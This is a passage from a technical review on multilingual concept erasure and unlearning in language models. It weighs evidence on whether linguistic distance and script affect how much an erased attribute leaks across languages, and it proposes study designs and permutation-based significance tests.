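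The two studies may disagree because they find directions differently. Boguraev and colleagues trained theirs to change the model's predictions, whereas Rahbar took his from a probe, which may pick up information the model doesn't use. Boguraev and colleagues also trained only on sentences the model handled correctly, so languages where the model fails were less likely to distort the trend.

The paper doesn't claim that syntax itself is the cause. Syntactic distance was correlated with how many tokens two languages share, how many related words they have, and how much their grammars overlap in a separate database. There were too few languages to separate these factors. The results do suggest that close languages share more of the directions a model uses for grammar. An eraser would leak less between them only if the information about the attribute outside those directions also shrinks, which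 a swap doesn't measure.

*Multilingual Amnesia* trained Aya-Expanse-8B on facts about fictional authors in ten languages, made the model forget two of the authors in one language, and measured how far the probability of the correct answers fell in the others, relative to its value before unlearning. Forgetting was weaker in more distant languages. The correlation was 0.35 to 0.40 for syntactic distance, depending on the unlearning method, 0.22 to 0.30 for differences in the sets of speech sounds, and 0.12 to 0.17 for phonological distance. Syntactic distance therefore had the strongest correlation of the three, but the comparison didn't include genealogical or geographic distance.

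Even syntactic distance explains only 12% to 16% of the variation. The published p-values, the smallest about 0.0001, match what you get by treating the 90 ordered language pairs as independent. The same mistake made Rahbar's steering trend look significant. Nobody seems to have rerun the analysis with permuted languages.

The results in *Multilingual Amnesia* are also asymmetric. Unlearning in English reduced the probability of the forgotten answers in Russian to 0.38 of its earlier value, while unlearning in Russian reduced the probability in English to 0.20. Typological distance is the same in both directions, so it can't explain such differences. Removing stereotypes worked differently from removing facts, since unlearning stereotypes in English made the model choose fewer stereotyped answers in all the languages tested. However, the languages started with different levels of bias, which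 made the size of the transfer hard to judge.

Debiasing experiments fit the prediction even less well. *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) applied INLP and four other methods in English, French, German or Dutch and measured bias scores in each. Debiasing in a language other than the tested one often worked best, and for English the best choice was Dutch. If closeness decided the outcome, debiasing in the tested language itself would work best, since its distance is zero. However, bias scores don't measure whether the attribute can still be decoded.

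### Predicting transfer from separate features

One number may be too crude a summary of how two languages differ. In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (September 2026), Harmsen, Garst and colleagues tried to predict how much pretraining on one language helps a model in another. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 387 separate grammatical features to predict published transfer scores for 24 languages, or 552 ordered pairs. They tested it on languages left out of training.

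The forest's predictions had a correlation of 0.705 with the real scores. A simple regression on overall typological similarity reached only 0.037, and adding script, genealogical and geographic distance raised this to 0.162. So grammatical features can help predict transfer in ways that a single distance misses. For erasure, whether two languages both mark gender on adjectives may matter more than whether they agree on a hundred other features. A leakage study could include a distance computed only from features related to the attribute, which Khan and colleagues' version of the database allows.

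The grammatical forest's original score overstates its advantage. A second forest, given only script, family, branch, region and the amount of Wikipedia text, scored 0.62, and with 24 languages the difference between the two could be due to chance. When Harmsen and colleagues repeated the tuning inside each training fold, the grammatical forest's score fell to 0.58.

They also held out whole groups of languages. The correlation was 0.729 when they left out one language family at a time and 0.776 when they left out one script at a time, slightly better than for the same pairs with one language left out. This suggests that the forest doesn't depend on training data from a closely related language. But in most of these tests the other language of the pair was probably still in the training data, so the forest could have learned how well that language transfers in general. When neither language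 of a pair was in the training data, the correlation fell to 0.41. This figure is more relevant for predicting leakage between two new languages.

### Designing a study of leakage and distance

These results suggest that the missing study should report the probes' scores before erasure alongside the distances, and drop any language where no probe works. Before dropping a language, it's worth trying other layers, using data kept apart from the final test, because each distant language lost makes a trend harder to detect. Rahbar's exclusions were the same for any cut-off between 50% and 60% accuracy. Checking several cut-offs this way shows whether the result depends on the choice.

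The study should use leakage rather than the raw score after erasure, and give every language the same number of labels. It should also run random projections through the same analysis. If their effect also varies with distance, as the effect of Rahbar's random steering directions did, part of any trend is unrelated to the attribute.

The significance test should permute languages, a method known as the Mantel test:

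1. Calculate the correlation between leakage and distance over all ordered pairs, leaving out pairs of a language with itself.
2. Shuffle the language names in the distance table, so that each language's whole row and column move together.
3. Recalculate the correlation, and repeat this thousands of times.
4. Count how often a shuffled correlation is at least as strong as the real one. That share is the p-value.

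A rank correlation suits this test better than a linear one, because leakage flattens out at large distances. *A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation* (2016) notes that the Mantel test detects only correlation between two sets of distances, so a null result doesn't show that the underlying variables are independent. Each model also needs its own analysis, because *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) found in a study of African languages that combining data from several models can reverse the sign of a correlation.

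Permuting all the languages freely still doesn't account for their families. Hindi and Urdu are so similar that they are hardly two separate observations. A stricter test shuffles languages only within their own branch, as Mathewson did. Rahbar's sample allows only 1,920 such arrangements, because five of its languages are Romance, eight form same-branch pairs and four are alone in their branch, so the result would depend largely on the Romance languages. A statistical model with separate baselines for source and left-out languages, like the one Boguraev and colleagues used, can also account for the difference between the two directions of a language pair.

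Fitting the eraser also requires holding out whole families. If the eraser's source languages include Spanish, Portuguese isn't a fair test of how it works in a distant language. With several source languages, the useful distance is probably the one to the nearest source language, since a single close relative may contribute the direction that matters. Leaving out one language at a time gives one leakage score per language, so 17 languages would yield 17 scores instead of 272. Twelve of Rahbar's 17 languages are Indo-European, so holding out that family would leave only Finnish, Estonian, Turkish, Basque and Arabic to fit the eraser on. His probes failed in two of those.

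## Whether a different script makes leakage worse

Typologically distant languages often use different scripts, so greater leakage between them could be due to grammar or script. For example, IMSAE had almost no effect in Russian when Shao and colleagues fitted it on English and Portuguese, but Russian differs from both in script and structure. No published study seems to have measured leakage while changing only the script. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of one language in two scripts, from unlearning, and from models trained on romanised text (text rewritten in Latin letters).

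### What a change of script does to the vectors

The Serbian word for "actress" is *glumica* in Latin letters and *глумица* in Cyrillic. A tokenizer splits the two spellings into different tokens, each with its own learned vector. Texts with the same meaning but different scripts therefore start from different vectors in the first layers, even when their languages are closely related. Later layers can make these vectors more similar, but studies disagree about by how much.

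Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found that models largely use different units for the same language when it is romanised. In Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, they identified the units (single neurons or autoencoder features) that respond mostly to one language, then romanised the same sentences and identified the units again. For most languages, fewer than 30% of the units in either set appeared in both, and romanised text shared almost none with English. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap for neurons peaked at about 30% in the middle layers. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the units much less, and overlap often stayed above 70% for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean.

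Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, reports more sharing between scripts. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert one to the other without loss. Karne fed 30 Serbian sentences in both scripts to five Gemma models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters and compared the autoencoder features active at the last token. Across scripts, the overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Paraphrases within one script overlapped by 0.54, so changing the script altered the features no more than rewording the sentence did. The overlap for the same sentence across scripts was 0.50 in the smallest model and 0.65 in the largest.

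Verma and colleagues counted only units that mark a particular language, which are the most likely to depend on script, while Karne counted every active feature, including any that encode meaning. Both Serbian scripts are also common in ordinary text, while machine-romanised Hindi or Thai is probably rare in training data.

Neither result tells us how much an eraser would leak, because a script can move the vectors a long way without affecting the attribute. Suppose we have every text in both scripts, and let uᵢ be the change in text i's vector when we convert it from Latin to Cyrillic. Averaging within each class and subtracting gives

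d_Cyrillic = d_Latin + (ū₁ − ū₀),

where ū₁ and ū₀ are the average changes in the two classes. If conversion moves every text by the same amount, the last term is zero and an eraser fitted on Latin text works equally well on Cyrillic, however large the shift is. A probe could then identify the script perfectly and still fail to recover the attribute.

Script makes leakage worse only if it affects the vectors of the two classes differently. Suppose the classes are 3 standard deviations apart in Latin, and the difference in script's average effect on them, ū₁ − ū₀, has length 1 and is at right angles to d_Latin. A new probe on Cyrillic text then scores 94% before erasure and 69% after, so leakage is 0.43. Script is most likely to affect the classes differently in the early layers, where gender is still tied to particular words such as *glumica*, whose Latin and Cyrillic tokens may not have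 similar vectors.

### Unlearning in five languages

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) chose their languages to separate script from language family. German shares both with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian shares only the family (Indo-European), and Chinese shares neither.

They translated TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, from English into the other four languages, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the facts. To make it forget two of the authors, they then trained it in one language to prefer replies such as "I'm not sure" to the correct answers, and asked about those authors in all five languages. A second model scored how well each answer matched the meaning of the correct one. They repeated the unlearning with five random sets of authors.

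The table comes from the version where the model had learned the facts in every language, so all five scores started between 92 and 100. Each entry is the change in score after unlearning.

| Unlearned in | Asked in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −88 | −8 | −45 | −19 | −49 |
| Chinese | −11 | −90 | −13 | −18 | −13 |
| German | −39 | −8 | −84 | −21 | −28 |
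| Russian | −13 | −7 | −13 | −85 | −11 |
| Turkish | −32 | −5 | −30 | −11 | −87 |

Averaged by type of pair, these entries show a loss of 42 points between English and German, which share a family and a script. The loss is 35 points between Turkish and either English or German, which share only a script, and 17 between Russian and either English or German, which share only a family. It is 11 for all the other pairs, which share neither. So sharing a script added about 25 points of transfer, and sharing a family about 7. In Gemma2-9B, which Xiang and colleagues ran only once, the averages for the first three types of pair were 63, 36 and 18, and the remaining pairs again lost the least.

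The individual comparisons are less certain. In the main experiment, where the model had learned the facts in only one language, unlearning in Turkish lowered the English score by 16 ± 13 points (95% interval) and unlearning in Chinese lowered it by 7 ± 9, so the intervals overlap widely. When the model had learned the facts in all five languages, the drops were 32 ± 13 and 11 ± 7, and the intervals just fail to overlap. In both experiments, unlearning in English also affected Turkish more than it affected German, although German has more in common with English.

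The averages also rest on very few languages, since Turkish is the only unrelated language in Latin script and Russian is the only related language in another script. Names may explain part of the effect. An invented author's name probably stays the same in English, German and Turkish, while Russian and Chinese translations usually respell it. A model that learns to refuse questions containing a certain name would refuse them in every language that spells it the same way. Shared first names could similarly help when erasing gender from biographies, but not when erasing grammatical number.

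To find where in the model unlearning acts, Xiang and colleagues compared the vectors for each English question and its translations layer by layer. Unlearning barely changed the similarity between languages until the later layers, where the model prepares the wording of its answer. Earlier layers did change somewhat, since a plot of the vectors for Chinese questions showed the original and unlearned models separated by layer 10. Xiang and colleagues also found that much of the removed knowledge was recoverable.

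Like the other unlearning studies, this one is only indirect evidence about linear erasure, because unlearning changes a model's weights and researchers judge it by the model's answers. The script effect could arise mostly in the late layers, where the model produces text in a particular script. If so, an eraser applied in the middle layers might show a smaller effect.

### Unlearning with romanised text

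Romanising a language changes its script but not its grammar. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* compares Hindi and Chinese in their original and romanised scripts, alongside English, Spanish and Italian. It measures forgetting by the p-value of a two-sample test, where higher is better and a value above 0.1 counts as success.

Most methods in the paper failed to carry forgetting across languages. The exception, UNLEARN, trains the model on the target facts and on unrelated control tasks, finds the directions of weight change specific to the target, and projects them out. With facts unlearned in English and Llama 3 tested in Spanish, UNLEARN scored 0.197, and none of the other six methods scored above 10⁻¹¹.

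The table gives UNLEARN's scores in Aya-23. The paper did not test transfer between Hindi and Chinese.

| Unlearned in | Tested in English | Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, romanised | Chinese, characters | Chinese, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.315 | 0.040 | 0.149 | 0.045 | 0.153 |
| Hindi, Devanagari | 0.008 | 0.194 | 0.156 | – | – |
| Hindi, romanised | 0.134 | 0.178 | 0.210 | – | – |
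| Chinese, characters | 0.0005 | – | – | 0.124 | 0.085 |
| Chinese, romanised | 0.086 | – | – | 0.116 | 0.184 |

Unlearning in English failed in Hindi and Chinese written in their usual scripts but succeeded in both once they were romanised. Hindi and Chinese scored almost the same, although only Hindi is related to English, which suggests that script mattered more than language family. Unlearning in romanised Hindi also transferred to English and to Devanagari Hindi. This is hard to reconcile with Verma and colleagues' finding that romanised text resembles neither, unless the facts lie outside the language-marking units they studied.

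The gain was less consistent in Llama 4. Forgetting in Devanagari Hindi scored 0.085 whether the source was English or romanised Hindi. Romanised Hindi still transferred to English far better than Devanagari Hindi did (0.159 against 0.001). P-values are also a poor measure of effect size, so the difference between 0.040 and 0.149 doesn't show how much more the model forgot.

The paper also tests unlearning the facts in every language but one, then measures the result in the language left out. For Devanagari Hindi in Aya-23, this scored 0.201, much better than unlearning in English alone. But the source languages apparently included romanised Hindi, and unlearning in that alone scored 0.178. A language isn't really left out if the fitting data include it in another script, and the same should apply when testing erasers.

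### Training on romanised text

A model may struggle with romanised Hindi because it has seldom seen Hindi written that way. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, avoided this problem by training new, small GPT-2 models, first on one language and then on that language together with English. For Arabic, Greek, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Thai, they trained one set of models on the original script and another on romanised text.

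They then showed each model pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which sentence it gave the higher probability. They placed a translation of the grammatical sentence in the model's first language before each pair. Positive transfer is the share of pairs where the translation changed a wrong choice to a right one, and negative transfer is the share where it did the opposite.

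Romanisation raised the rates of both positive and negative transfer, but positive transfer rose more. The gap between them widened when English was added later in training. The rise in negative transfer was not statistically significant, but with only seven languages the test had little power.

Because each language's grammar stayed the same, these results show that script alone can limit how strongly two languages interact in a model. They don't show that script affects leakage, since strong transfer and high leakage can occur together, as they did in mBERT.

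### Designs that separate script from grammar

Four designs would apply the recovery test to this question directly.

The cleanest test uses one language in two scripts, such as Serbian. It fits an eraser on labelled texts in Latin script, then measures leakage on new texts in both Latin and Cyrillic. Converting the same test texts by software keeps the topic, wording and labels constant. Each text and its converted copy must go into the same training or test set, as translations do. If leakage is 0.1 in both scripts, changing the script alone does not increase leakage in that model. If it is 0.1 in Latin and 0.6 in Cyrillic, the difference comes from the script, either directly or because the model has seen less text in Cyrillic.

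A positive result in Serbian would be strong evidence, because both scripts are common and Karne found a lot of overlap between them. A null result would be weaker evidence about languages whose second script is rare in the training data.

**Related languages in different scripts** are closer to what people face in practice. Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar, but Hindi uses Devanagari and Urdu a form of the Arabic script. Low leakage between them would show that a model can share an attribute across scripts when the grammar is similar. High leakage would be harder to interpret, because their formal vocabularies also differ and there is no clean conversion between the scripts. If the change of script didn't increase leakage in Serbian, vocabulary or the amount of training text would be the more likely cause. The test also requires probes that work before erasure, and Rahbar's agreement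 probes failed in both Hindi and Urdu.

**Unrelated languages in one script** test the opposite case. An English eraser that leaks less in Turkish than in Korean or Japanese would suggest that a shared script helps even without a shared family. The comparison is fair only if the languages are about equally far from English in grammar. Issam and colleagues list 15 languages in order of syntactic distance from English, and several neighbours on the list differ in script:

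| Latin script | Different script |
|---|---|
| Polish | Russian |
| Indonesian | Greek |
| Vietnamese | Arabic |
| Turkish | Korean |

If script makes no difference, leakage is equally likely to be higher on either side of each pair, so it would be higher in the right-hand column all four times with probability 1 in 16. A convincing test therefore needs more than four pairs. Texts in every language also have to express the attribute. Turkish and Indonesian have no separate words for "he" and "she", so a biography in either language gives fewer clues to its subject's gender, and the probe may be weak even before erasure. Sentiment would be a better attribute to test.

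The cheapest design is **romanised input with the eraser unchanged**. Fit an eraser on English, apply it to Hindi in Devanagari and to the same texts romanised, and train a new probe on each. The scores before erasure have to come from the same script as the scores after it. Three outcomes are possible:

1. The attribute is equally decodable before erasure in both versions, and leakage is lower in the romanised one. Script was then part of the reason that the eraser failed on Devanagari, and the leakage that remains comes from grammar, vocabulary or the change of corpus.
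2. Leakage is the same in both versions. Either script isn't the obstacle, or romanised Hindi is as far from English as Devanagari is, as Verma and colleagues found for language-marking units. A model trained on romanised text, like those of Issam and colleagues, could tell these explanations apart.
3. The probe does much worse on romanised text even before erasure. The model then probably reads this spelling badly, and lower leakage afterwards could simply reflect a weak probe.

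In the first case, romanising the input could lower leakage in a language without labels, although the model would have to work with romanised text from then on. Romanising wouldn't help in practice in the second and third cases.

In all four designs, token counts can differ between scripts. If a tokenizer splits Cyrillic words into more pieces than Latin ones, the average over a text's tokens may change for reasons unrelated to the attribute. Karne checked that the two versions of each sentence had similar token counts, and a leakage study should do the same or match texts by length.

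The layer matters too, so each design should test several layers. If leakage in Cyrillic is high in the first layers but close to the Latin level in the middle ones, erasing in the middle layers would avoid the script problem without labelled Cyrillic texts. If leakage stays high in every layer, an eraser for Cyrillic would need labelled Cyrillic texts, which a team could make by converting its labelled Latin texts to Cyrillic.
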